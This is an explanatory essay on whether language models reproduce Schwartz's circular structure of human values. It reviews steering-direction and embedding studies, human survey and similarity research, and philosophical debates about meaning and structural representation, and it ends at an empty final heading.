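# Human value structure in language models and whether it shows that they understand values

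## The value circle and what it means to find it in a model

The theory of human values that psychologists use most arranges values in a circle. Values with compatible aims, such as looking after one's friends and wanting justice for everyone, sit side by side, while values with conflicting aims, such as looking after other people and wanting power over them, sit on opposite sides. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups looked for the same arrangement inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting how text continues. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) extracted a "direction" from one such model for each of 20 values. A direction is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that separates text expressing the value from text that does not. When they plotted the 20 directions in two dimensions, the values fell roughly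 in the order that psychologists had found in people. The fit was far from perfect, with a rank correlation of about 0.51 between the similarities of the directions and the similarities that the circle predicts, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

A model could show this order because it has some grasp of what values are, but it could also do so for more mundane reasons. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of the theory and of how researchers turn data from a questionnaire or a model into a map.

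### Schwartz's theory

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed the theory. He defined values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Achievement is a value in this sense because someone can care about it at work, in sport and in what they hope for their child, whereas wanting a particular promotion is tied to one job. The importance a person gives a value matters as much as its content, because nearly everyone thinks well of both safety and freedom, and people differ mainly in which one they give up when they cannot have both.

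In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), Schwartz traces values to three requirements of human survival: meeting people's biological needs, coordinating with others, and keeping groups alive and doing well. Because people everywhere face these requirements, he expects people in every culture to recognise the values that come from them.

The first full version of the theory, from 1992, had ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) split six of them into narrower values and made face and humility separate values, for a total of 19. Both versions sort the values into the same four higher-order groups, each an arc of the circle. The table's rows follow the order of the circle, so the last row is next to the first.

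| Arc of the circle | Ten values (1992) | 19 values (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation |
| On the border | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, power over people (dominance), power through resources |
| On the border | | Face (protecting one's public image) |
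| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) |
| On the border | | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Benevolence as caring, benevolence as dependability, universalism as concern for all people, as protection of nature, as tolerance |

Some of the names are misleading. Conservation means keeping things as they are, while protecting nature comes under universalism. Benevolence is concern only for people we have regular contact with, and concern for everyone else also comes under universalism.

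The order of the values comes from whether a single decision can serve two of them at once. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, defying an authority serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. Benevolence and power also conflict. A manager whose colleague falls ill can cover for the colleague, which serves benevolence at the expense of power, or use the absence to take over the colleague's team, which does the reverse. Across many such decisions, two broad oppositions emerge, one between openness to change and conservation and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

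Schwartz claims that values blend into one another around a circle, like colours on a colour wheel. This is a stronger claim than that values differ along two oppositions, which would only divide them into four separate groups. Hedonism, for example, belongs between achievement and stimulation because it shares self-interest with the first and a desire for experience with the second. Values become gradually less compatible with distance around the circle, and those on opposite sides conflict, so the circle can be used to predict both compatibility and conflict.

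The circle also predicts how values relate to attitudes and behaviour. If an attitude or behaviour goes strongly with one value, its link to the other values should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle. In Schwartz's example, religiosity has its most positive relation with tradition, and the relation declines along both sides until it reaches hedonism. This makes the order of the values testable, because a single value in the wrong place would break the pattern.

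Diagrams of the circle usually space the values evenly, but Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) point out that the theory concerns only their order. Two values drawn exactly opposite each other are not necessarily the two most in conflict. Scoring a model numerically against the circle therefore requires an assumption about spacing that is not part of the theory.

### From answers to a map

Researchers now mostly test for this structure in people with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It has 57 one-sentence descriptions of people, three for each of the 19 values. One item for hedonism is "It is important to her to have a good time." Respondents rate how much the person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The items never mention values as such, on the assumption that people can recognise their own values in somebody else even if they have never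 put them into words.

Some people give high marks to everything, so researchers first subtract each person's average rating from their score for each value. Suppose a respondent averages 4.5 over all 57 items, 5.5 over the three on caring for those close to her and 2 over the three on dominance. Her centred scores are +1 for caring and −2.5 for dominance, which show how much each matters to her relative to the rest. Researchers then correlate the centred scores for every pair of values across the sample. If people who rate caring above their own average tend to rate dominance below it, the correlation for that pair is negative. The similarity matrix is the table of correlations for all 171 pairs of the 19 values.

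A table of 171 numbers is hard to read, so the next step is multidimensional scaling (MDS). This method converts similarities into dissimilarities and places the values on a plane so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. The match is usually imperfect, since 19 values rarely fit exactly into two dimensions. A round layout is weak evidence for the theory, because MDS can spread items into a disc or rings when they are all about equally dissimilar. A better test is whether the values end up next to the neighbours the theory predicts.

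A table of distances also doesn't determine the map's orientation. To compare two maps, researchers use Procrustes alignment, which rotates, reflects and rescales one map until it lies as closely as possible over the other, without changing the relative positions of its points. Abootorabi and colleagues turned their map to match the standard drawing before they printed it. The evidence in their picture is therefore that benevolence has the expected neighbours, not that it appears on the familiar side.

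### The same steps inside a model

A language model splits a text into short pieces, gives each piece a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them using the surrounding text. Researchers can extract an embedding from this process, which is a single list of often several thousand numbers that represents a word or a whole text. Similar texts have similar embeddings, so a sentence about sitting up with a sick friend (benevolence) will normally be closer to one about cooking for an elderly neighbour than to one about making subordinates obey (power).

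The psychologists' procedure works on embeddings with almost no change. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* that each survey item has a row of ratings from many people, and that a model's embedding of the item is also a row of numbers. A similarity matrix can be computed from either kind of row and then analyzed with MDS and Procrustes alignment.

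The two matrices measure different things, however, and much of the dispute about what a match means stems from this difference. In the survey, benevolence and universalism are close because people who give more weight to one tend to give more weight to the other. In the embeddings, they are close because their descriptions are similar in whatever respects the model has learned to represent, which doesn't require anyone to prioritize either value.

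An embedding summarises a text, whereas activations are the numbers a model computes at a given layer while processing it. Researchers look for value directions in the activations. To find a direction for benevolence, they collect questions with two answers each, one expressing benevolence and one neutral. They run both answers through the model, record the activations, subtract the neutral set from the benevolent set, and average the differences. This largely cancels out whatever the paired answers share, such as their topic, and leaves a direction in the space of activations that runs from neutral text towards benevolent text. They find a direction for power in the same way, using a second collection of answers.

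Researchers measure how similar two arrows are by the angle between them, usually using its cosine, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Before measuring the angles, Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of all 20 arrows from each one, much as survey researchers subtract a respondent's own average. This removes what the arrows share because they all express a value. It also means that when benevolence and power are opposed in their data, they are opposed relative to the other 18 values, as in the survey.

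Maps of this kind show how directions are arranged, and two other tools give evidence about what the directions do. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers might train it on activations from a thousand texts, each labelled for whether it expresses benevolence, and then test it on texts it has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about benevolence that a simple rule can extract, though the model may not use that information.

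In steering, researchers add the benevolence direction to the model's activations while it is running and check how its output changes, for example whether it picks the benevolent answer to a two-option question more often. They can also measure spillover, which is a change in a value they did not target. For example, adding benevolence might make the model choose answers that favour power less often. For every pair of values, the circle predicts whether steering towards one should strengthen or weaken the other.

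### Three readings of a match

A close match between a model's map and the map from people has three possible interpretations, which differ in how much they attribute to the model.

The most modest reading is that the model inherits the structure from text. People who write about caring for a friend often mention kindness or fairness nearby and seldom mention crushing rivals. A model that learns to predict such writing will pick up these regularities, and its representations will then place benevolence near universalism and far from power, whether or not this placement affects anything it does. Pellert and colleagues similarly describe embeddings as relationships of meaning that models derive from statistical regularities in language use. On this reading, the circle in the model is a fact about human writing. This can be tested, because much cruder methods, which nobody would credit with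 understanding anything, should then find some of the same structure in the same texts.

Competence is a bigger claim. A model that is competent with benevolence can recognise it in wordings and situations unlike those it learned from, and can apply it, for example by working out what a benevolent colleague would do when helping one person means letting another down. A map cannot establish this. The model has to be tested on new cases against human judgement, which is less consistent than one might hope. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark the values expressed in social media posts. One post said that not every disability is visible. Its raters all agreed that it expressed universal concern and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility, because some read it as a reminder to be humble about what one assumes of others. A model's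 answer about humility in that post therefore cannot be simply right or wrong. Competence scores depend on whose judgements the researchers use, and whether a high score would amount to understanding depends on what understanding is, which philosophers disagree about.

The functional reading concerns the model's own judgements and choices. On this reading, a change to one value changes the related ones as the circle predicts, so a model pushed towards benevolence also leans towards universalism and away from power. Abootorabi and colleagues motivate their study by contrasting a direction that captures what a value means, which should also carry that value's relations to other values, with one that shifts the answers by a shortcut. For example, a "benevolence" direction might merely make the model prefer answers with warm words in them. It would do well on questions about benevolence but have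 no systematic effect on power. A map that matches the circle does not rule this out, because it shows where directions lie, not what happens when the model uses them.

All three readings can be true of one model. A language model learns mostly from text, so any competence it has with values probably comes from regularities in text, and that competence may in turn shape its choices. But one reading can also be true without the others. A model might reproduce the pattern of human writing and still apply the values clumsily, or it might identify values expertly in other people's posts while its own answers follow a different rule. A model's choices could conceivably fit the circle even if the directions extracted by one particular method form no recognisable ring.

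None of the readings implies that the model holds the values. The circle describes how values are related, not which ones a person puts first. Someone who cares most about power and someone who cares most about their friends fit the same circle, on opposite sides. So even a perfect circle in a model would not show whether the model favours benevolence over power, or whether it favours anything. Schwartz and Cieciuch also describe people's values as arousing emotion when activated, motivating action, and keeping a fairly stable order of importance over time. Functional structure comes closest to this, because it concerns choices. But a model that turns down power after researchers have steered it towards benevolence may only be keeping a character consistent, as a novelist does with a character whose values the novelist does not share.

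## What the value circle measures in people

Comparing a model with "the human value circle" requires choosing among several findings about people. Psychologists have obtained a circle by correlating people's ratings of how important values are, by asking people how similar the values are, by timing their answers, by tracking how their values change, and by following individuals from hour to hour. The results are similar, but they describe different things, and some fit the theory much better than others. A model can therefore match one of these results without matching another.

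### Which values the same people prize

The best-known circle describes which priorities go together across people. For his 1992 study, Schwartz had people in 20 countries rate values such as "equality" and "obedient" as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). He then correlated the ratings across people and mapped the correlations. By 2009, more than 200 samples from over 70 countries supported the circle, according to *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* by Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues. Adjacent values tended to correlate positively, opposing values correlated negatively or not at all, and values a quarter of the way round fell in between. Schwartz and Cieciuch later tested the PVQ-RR questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and the map of the combined data put the 19 values in the predicted order.

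Single samples fit the predicted order less closely. Only one of the 40 samples in Schwartz's 1992 study matched it perfectly, according to Bardi, Lee and colleagues in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*. Schwartz scored the others by counting how many swaps of neighbouring values would produce the predicted order. Among the individual items, 44 of the 56 kept to their predicted region across cultures, according to Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007) in *Basic human values*.

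The correlation between people's ratings of two values is different from the values' similarity in meaning. In an invented example, four people rate social justice and social order, with the following centred scores.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social justice | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Social order | −1 | −2 | +2 | +1 |

All four people might agree that justice and order are fairly close in meaning, since both concern how a society should be run. But the correlation between the rows is −0.8, because the people who rated justice above their own average rated order below it. If researchers asked four other people, the correlation could turn positive without any change in what the words mean.

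The survey circle therefore describes a population. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of general practitioners, who presumably need to value both achievement and benevolence to do well. In a sample of these doctors, the two values might be next to each other, although they are on opposite sides of the circle for people in general. Values on opposite sides are also not opposite in meaning. Bardi and colleagues point out that freedom and obedience are not antonyms. They conflict only because people often have to choose between them.

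### Doubts about the survey circle

One objection to centring is that it produces some negative correlations whatever people's priorities are. Once researchers subtract each person's average, that person's scores for the 19 values add up to zero, so a high score on one value has to come with lower scores on others. If all 19 scores vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1/18, or about −0.06. Maps made from centred ratings also tend to be rounder than maps made from raw ones.

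Bardi and colleagues reply that centring does not determine which values offset each other. This seems right, because centring spreads a slight negative correlation evenly over all pairs of values, and that cannot place benevolence next to universalism or power opposite them. Centring can exaggerate the oppositions in the circle, but the order of the values has to come from people's answers.

Pakizeh and colleagues raise a different doubt about the maps, warning that the scaling methods behind most of the evidence are of limited use for detecting circles. One remedy is to draw the map twice, once freely and once with the values forced into the regions the theory predicts, and see how much worse the forced map fits. Another is to express the circle as a statistical model and test it directly. Such tests had given contradictory results, so Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing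 the Circular Structure of Human Values*, combined correlations from many studies in a single test. They tested a quasi-circumplex, a circle on which the values need not be evenly spaced.

Values may shade into one another, but Schwartz and colleagues concluded from a study of 6,059 people in ten countries that the 19 values can be told apart. The scores can still be noisy. In a sample of school pupils that Bardi and colleagues studied, the items for tradition were only weakly consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.47, where 1 is perfect), while those for achievement were more consistent (0.79). If a value is slightly out of place on a map, the questionnaire may simply measure it badly.

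Some deviations may reflect real differences between groups. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues describe one Brazilian survey in which hedonism merged with stimulation and another in which stimulation swapped places with benevolence. Proposed explanations include sampling students instead of the general population, different understandings of the same value words, and a country's level of development.

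### How alike people judge the values to be

Survey researchers infer how values relate from ratings of their importance. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues instead asked people directly how similar the values were, in seven studies with 1,086 participants in Britain and Brazil. In one study, 109 students rated all 120 pairs of 16 values on a slider from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("extremely similar"). The researchers averaged the ratings, mapped the values with MDS and used Procrustes alignment to compare the map with Schwartz's model. They repeated this with other tasks. The last column of the table gives the fit, where 1 is a perfect match.

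| Task | Participants | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the similarity of 16 values | 109 | 0.86 |
| Rate the similarity of the ten broad values, with definitions | 111 British, 69 Brazilian | 0.89 and 0.92 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten broad ones | 156 | 0.80 |
| Compare the 57 with the four higher-order groups | 107 | 0.68 |
| Place the 57 on the theory's two dimensions | 167 British, 86 Brazilian | 0.73 and 0.72 |
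| Sort the 57 into piles | 129 | 0.49 |
| Arrange the 57 freely on a screen | 152 | 0.71 |

These figures are limited evidence. The researchers compared the maps with positions for the four higher-order groups that they had estimated by eye from Schwartz's 1992 maps. A high fit therefore means that values landed in the right quarter of the circle, but they may not have followed the finer order within it. Some tasks also gave participants a good deal of help, since those who placed values on the two dimensions had just read a summary of Schwartz's theory.

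Sorting into piles gave people no such guidance, and it produced the worst fit. The circle flattened into a single contrast, roughly between values about other people (self-transcendence and conservation) and values about oneself (self-enhancement and openness). The researchers suspect that the method caused this, because participants who make only a few piles record only a few distinctions. But conservation values also partly merged with self-transcendence values when people arranged them freely on a screen, so the contrast is probably not just an artefact of sorting. People seem to regard obeying and helping as related because both are about how one treats others, even though the theory assigns them to different motives.

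The 152 people who did the free arrangement also rated how important each value was to them. The map of meaning from their arrangements and the map of importance from their ratings matched at 0.74, so the two are clearly related but not the same. The researchers also tested each participant's arrangement separately, and only 90 of the 152 (59%) matched Schwartz's model better than chance. The average map is therefore tidier than most participants' own picture of the values. More educated participants matched the model more closely, with a correlation of 0.28, perhaps because they had thought more about values or were better with abstract words.

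### Whether meaning explains the survey circle

The resemblance between the two maps raises a possibility that Pakizeh and colleagues had described some years earlier. Someone filling in a values survey might consult her own motives for only the first few items and rate the rest by what the words mean. If she rates "helpful" highly, she also rates "forgiving" highly because the two words are related in meaning. The circle found in surveys would then reflect how the words are related rather than how people's motives are. A language model with a good command of word meanings could answer a questionnaire the same way.

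Pakizeh and colleagues tested the idea with response times. They assumed that judging one value speeds up the judgement of another if the two are linked in memory. In their first experiment, 44 students rated the importance of 40 values, presented in 20 pairs. The students rated the second value of a pair faster when it came from the same part of the circle as the first or from the opposite side. They were slowest when the two values were a moderate distance apart. The theory predicts this pattern if both compatibility and conflict count as links.

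In a second experiment, 52 students chose which value in each pair was more important. This time they took longest to choose between similar values and were quickest to choose between opposing ones, presumably because people who care about one of two opposing values usually care less about the other and know it.

In the third experiment, 48 students rated importance as before, then rated how related in meaning the values in each pair were, from 0 to 3. Students answered faster when the values were more related in meaning. But when the researchers controlled for this statistically, answers were still faster for values that were near each other or opposite on the circle. Pairs closer in meaning also differed less in importance, but the correlation was only −0.26, so how related a student thought two values were only weakly predicted whether the student gave them similar importance.

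These experiments are the best direct evidence that the human circle reflects more than word meaning, but they don't rule out a purely semantic explanation. A single rating on a four-point scale is a coarse measure of meaning, so controlling for it can leave some of the influence of meaning in place. "Related in meaning" is also ambiguous for opposites, since some people will call freedom and obedience unrelated while others will see them as closely related by contrast.

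### What happens when one value changes

If the circle arises from conflicts between motives, changing one value should change the others predictably. Maio and colleagues tested this with 175 students, later excluding nine who were suspicious of the study's purpose. The students ranked 16 values, four from each higher-order group. They then saw an invented ranking, presented as the average for students at their university, with one group of values at the top, and read a flattering account of people with such priorities. Afterwards they ranked 16 different values, so any effect on these had to spread from the values the researchers had promoted.

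Students who saw self-transcendence values at the top ranked the new self-transcendence values an average of 2.3 places higher than they had ranked the old ones. Self-enhancement values dropped by 2.6 places. Openness and conservation values, which lie on either side, moved by less than half a place, and these shifts did not differ reliably from those in a control group. In the other three versions of the experiment, the promoted values also rose, the opposite values fell, and the values on either side stayed roughly where they were.

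Rankings have the same arithmetical problem as centred scores, since one value can rise only if another falls. If the losses had been spread evenly, each of the other three groups would have dropped by about 0.8 places, but nearly all of the loss fell on the opposing group. The students could not have copied this pattern from the invented ranking, which gave opposing and unrelated values similarly low positions. They may still have inferred from the flattering description what sort of person they were supposed to resemble and answered accordingly. The effect also had to last only for a single session.

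Maio and colleagues then used priming to study behaviour. In priming, people see words related to a value during an unrelated task. In one experiment, 58 students unscrambled sentences containing words about security, self-direction or clothing. They then worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons while the researchers noted how soon they reached for a wipe or asked for a new pen. Students primed with security did so sooner than those primed with self-direction. In another experiment, with 60 students, those primed with self-direction were more curious about quiz answers than those primed with security. In both experiments, however, neither primed group differed significantly from the control group. A further experiment, with 112 students, compared the effects of priming achievement and benevolence. Priming achievement improved performance on word puzzles and reduced offers of help to the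 experimenter, while priming benevolence did the opposite. Psychologists have since had trouble replicating many priming effects of this kind, so the ranking experiment is stronger evidence.

Outside the laboratory, many things influence a person's values at once. Bardi and colleagues tested whether values would still change in an orderly way. They followed 811 school pupils over nine months, 129 university students over a year, another 119 over their first three months at university, and 135 Australian adults over two years. For each value, they subtracted each person's earlier score from the later one, then correlated these changes across people and mapped them. The changes formed roughly the same circle as the values themselves. People who came to care more about one value tended to care slightly more about its neighbours and less about its opposites.

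There were exceptions. Universalism and benevolence swapped positions in three of the four studies. Among the students followed for three months, those who came to care more about stimulation tended to care less about hedonism, its neighbour on the circle. The two main dimensions accounted for only about a third of the variation in how people changed. Because these studies were not experiments, they show that changes go together but not that one causes another. Only the experiment by Maio and colleagues addresses causation.

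Bardi and colleagues suggest that someone who has come to care more about both conformity and self-direction will feel torn whenever a boss asks for something objectionable, and that after enough of these conflicts one of the two values weakens. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues found support for this in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, which used 13 samples of children and adolescents from seven cultures. Those whose values fitted the circle poorly at the start showed more value change afterwards. On this account, people's values form a circle partly because people have to live with their choices.

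### The circle within one person

These correlations across people don't guarantee that the circle exists within an individual. Taller people may weigh more than shorter ones, for example, but no adult gets taller by gaining weight. One way to test this is to check whether a single person's ratings form a coherent profile, so that someone who ranks benevolence first also ranks universalism near the top and power near the bottom. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues cite earlier research that found such profiles in 17 European countries, and in Britain, the United States and Iran.

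Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, collected reports on 13,873 activities from 374 people. Participants' phones prompted them seven times a day for a week to say what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and how important various values had been to them while doing it. The researchers call these momentary ratings value states, to distinguish them from value traits, the lasting priorities that a questionnaire measures. When people were doing something they had chosen, their value states formed the circle, but the order of importance was quite different from the one in their questionnaires.

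*Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure* (Skimina, 2020) gives an example of why differences between people and changes within one person can't be inferred from each other. People who engage in religious practices more often tend to value tradition more, but they don't tend to place more value on benevolence towards those close to them. Yet a person values that kind of benevolence more while praying than at other times, perhaps because people pray for their families.

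Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, compared four structures, those of traits and of states, each across people and within them. They used the PVQ-RR and a week of phone reports at three points several weeks apart, with 449, 293 and 218 participants. All four structures were stable over time and consistent with the circle to some degree, but each deviated from it somewhere. The researchers argue that states within a person come closest to what the theory is about, because that is where someone experiences two values as compatible or in conflict. On this view, the survey circle, which has by far the most data behind it, reflects the same conflicts less directly.

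### Which human finding a model can match

The geometry of values in a model is closest to the circle of judged similarity, because neither depends on anyone's priorities. The angle between two directions corresponds to a participant's position on the slider. This geometry should still match the survey circle fairly well. In the study where the same people supplied both maps, the two matched at 0.74. A model that had learned what values mean to those people, but not which values each person prioritizes, would therefore score about 0.74 against their survey map, so a fit of that size isn't evidence that a model has learned anything beyond meaning.

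The pile-sorting result suggests that comparing a model's map with people's own sorting would be more informative than comparing it with Schwartz's theory. A map that merges conservation with self-transcendence departs from the theory but may match how people sort the concepts when nobody tells them what to look for. For probes, which pick out values in descriptions of what people do or say, the closest human data are judgements of how well behaviours fit values. *Mental Representations of Values and Behaviors* (Lins De Holanda Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2021) collected such judgements in three studies.

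Steering a model is comparable to the experiments on change, especially the ranking experiment. Based on that experiment, steering toward one value should raise compatible values, lower opposing ones, and barely move the two groups at the sides. The last prediction distinguishes a circle from a general tendency for one value to gain at the expense of all the rest. The arithmetic problem also applies to steering. If a steered model has to choose between a benevolent answer and a power-seeking one, any gain for benevolence is automatically a loss for power, so evidence of conflict has to come from tests in which both could rise.

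Comparing survey answers with the correlations found across people requires many respondents, and a single model that fills in the PVQ-RR once yields only one profile. Researchers can instead check whether that profile is coherent, as they would for an individual, or give the model many decisions and compare the results with value states. It is then fair to compare the model with individual people, who often fit the value circle poorly, rather than with the average of thousands, which fits much better.

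## What would count as understanding values

If a model's map of human values matches people's judgements of how similar those values are, the model has learned something about how the values relate. Whether it therefore understands them depends on what understanding requires, which linguists and philosophers disagree about. Some treat the map as direct evidence of understanding, while others treat it as a record of how people write.

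### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents people use them to convey. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Intents usually concern something outside language; for example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants something to happen to a window. The system's training data contains the expressions but not the intents.

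They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable carrying messages between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus becomes so good at predicting the replies that it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when a bear chases the other islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it never learned what "stick" or "bear" refers to.

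Bender and Koller accept that neural networks capture similarity in meaning, but consider similarity only a weak reflection of meaning. On their view, a map of values that places benevolence next to universalism shows that people write about the two in similar ways. Even if the map were perfectly accurate, the model would have no link between the word "benevolence" and anybody's kindness.

The argument covers only systems trained on form alone. Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data pair text with something else, such as labelled answers to reading tests, and they accept that photographs or records of successful conversations could supply some meaning. Developers now train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images too, so the argument applies most directly to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Bender and Koller also tested an older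 model. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, released in 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!", whereas current chatbots give sensible advice. That weakens the prediction that systems trained only on form will fail, although a defender could attribute the better answers to the extra training.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the octopus thought experiment's assumption that a word's meaning depends on what it refers to. A postage stamp could be made of glass, consist of a barcode or be larger than a house, and we would still recognise it, because a stamp is roughly whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to get it delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore lies mostly in its links to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. Similarly, few people can say what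 force or mass ultimately is, but f = ma means something to them because it relates force, mass and acceleration.

This theory suits value words better than words like "coconut" or "bear". Piantadosi and Hill use "justice" as an example of a meaningful word with no discernible referent. If its meaning lies in its relations to fairness, rights and punishment, a model that represents those relations has part of that meaning. Piantadosi and Hill also say that we can tell what a model means only from how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture, training data or training objective. On this view, value geometry is the right kind of evidence for whether a model understands values.

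Placing values correctly on a circle is still thin evidence of understanding them, because a conceptual role is much richer than a position. The equation f = ma implies that doubling the mass doubles the force needed for the same acceleration, while the angle between a "force" direction and a "mass" direction would only show that the two are related. The role of benevolence includes the facts that an accidental favour doesn't count as kindness and that a bribe isn't a gift. A model could place benevolence correctly among the other values and still get both facts wrong.

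Both sides describe text as a projection of what people have in mind, but they disagree about how much of that a learner can recover. Bender and Koller consider recovery hopeless without independent access to people's intents. Piantadosi and Hill point out that physicists can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one, and that we can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. People's concepts produced the text in a similar way. These analogies show that recovery is possible in principle, but not that ordinary text preserves enough information about values for a learner to recover them.

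*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contains two other replies to the sceptics. Mandelkern and Linzen note that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. If so, "benevolence" in a model's output refers to benevolence however the model's directions are arranged, and their arrangement affects only how well the model can handle the concept. Pavlick replies that researchers should settle the question by studying models' representations, not by thought experiment alone.

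Sceptics can reply that even theories of meaning based on inference need some grounding in interaction with the world, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues. Someone who says "this is a cat" has to connect the sentence to what they perceive and to what they do next. For values, the equivalent might be seeing a child share her lunch and saying "that was kind". In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

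### Newman's objection

If relations do matter to meaning, we still need to know how much a match between two sets of relations shows. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman gave a reason to think it shows little. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that any collection of things can have any structure, as long as it has enough members (Bueno and Meier, 2019, *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*).

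The four arcs of the value circle can be matched to any four objects, such as a spoon, a key, a coin and a button in a drawer. We can pair the spoon with openness to change, the key with self-transcendence, the coin with conservation and the button with self-enhancement, and call two objects "neighbours" if their arcs are adjacent. The spoon is then a neighbour of the key and the button, and it lies opposite the coin. The drawer now has exactly the structure of the value circle, but we have learned only that it contains four objects.

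*Is Structure Not Enough* states the general result as a theorem. Let U be a set with a relation R among its members, and let V be any set at least as large. Pair each member x of U with a different member r(x) of V, and define a relation R′ on V that holds between r(x) and r(y) exactly when R holds between x and y. The paired members of V then have the same structure under R′ as U has under R. This always works because in set theory any collection of pairs is a relation, however arbitrary.

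The trick depends on inventing the relation after the pairing. Researchers who map values in models can't do that, because they assign each direction to the value whose texts produced it and use the angle between directions as the relation. Twenty values can go around a circle in about 6 × 10¹⁶ different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, so a close match is very unlikely to be luck. Bueno and Meier similarly defend scientific theories by arguing that once a theory specifies which objects and relations it is about, whether they have a given structure is an empirical question.

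Researchers can still regain some of this freedom without noticing, because a model has many layers and there are several ways to extract directions and compare maps. If they try many combinations and report the best one, a good match is weaker evidence. They can avoid this by fixing their choices in advance or making them on separate data.

Another part of the problem remains even when the match is genuine. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of the objection. On the first, knowing a structure amounts to knowing how many things there are, while on the second, it means knowing how certain relations are structured but not which relations they are. The second reading fits language models quite well. If the directions form a circle, that alone doesn't establish whether the relation behind it is compatibility between motives, shared vocabulary,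 shared topics or the kinds of people who write about each value.

### When a resemblance matters

A system's representations can also genuinely mirror the structure of what they represent without the system relying on that match when it uses them. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* points out that this often happens, and proposes that a matching structure can help to determine what representations mean only if the system uses the match.

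In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) give a causal account of what it is for a system to use a resemblance. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. A resemblance therefore matters if making it worse would make the system less successful at its task. Their main example is a rat in a maze. Certain cells in its brain fire at particular places, and cells for nearby places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity resembles the layout of the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine an experiment that distorts this pattern. If the rat is using the resemblance, it should get worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion.

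A thermostat is different because it doesn't depend on how its states resemble one another. Its metal strip does mirror temperature, since its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 34 °C than to its shape at 17 °C. But an engineer could scramble the shapes, and the thermostat would work just as well as long as each shape still switched the furnace correctly. The strip is a detector, so its states only have to respond to the right temperatures.

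The experiment on the rat changes only its brain, so one might object that the brain pattern, not its resemblance to the maze, explains whether the rat finds its food. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the pattern determines what the rat does, but its success also depends on the maze. If somebody rebuilt the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat would find its food again.

The same test could be applied to a model. Suppose it has to predict how a woman will behave, given only that she turned down a promotion to nurse a friend. If the model uses the arrangement of the values, it can go from benevolence to the neighbouring value, universalism, and predict that she would support a charity for refugees. Moving the universalism direction next to power should then make such predictions worse. If the model instead has 20 separate detectors, each with its own effects on the output, the move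 should make little difference, because the circle would play no more part in the predictions than the order of the shapes does in the thermostat. Steering is a slightly different experiment because it doesn't change how the directions are arranged.

Success on such a task would also have limited meaning. The value circle can be accurate or inaccurate about people, just as the rat's map can be about a maze. A model that needs the circle to predict people's behaviour is using knowledge of human values, which is a form of competence. The model's own choices may or may not follow the circle, but there is nothing comparable to the maze against which to judge them correct.

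Gładziejewski and Miłkowski discuss Morgan's argument that maps and detectors work in the same way, since the states of any reliable detector mirror its target. They answer with the scrambled thermostat and with the fact that a map works even when its target is absent, for example when someone plans a trip for next year. For values, this suggests testing models on conflicts that nobody has described to them, where the text contains no expression of a value for a detector to respond to.

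### Understanding a value without holding it

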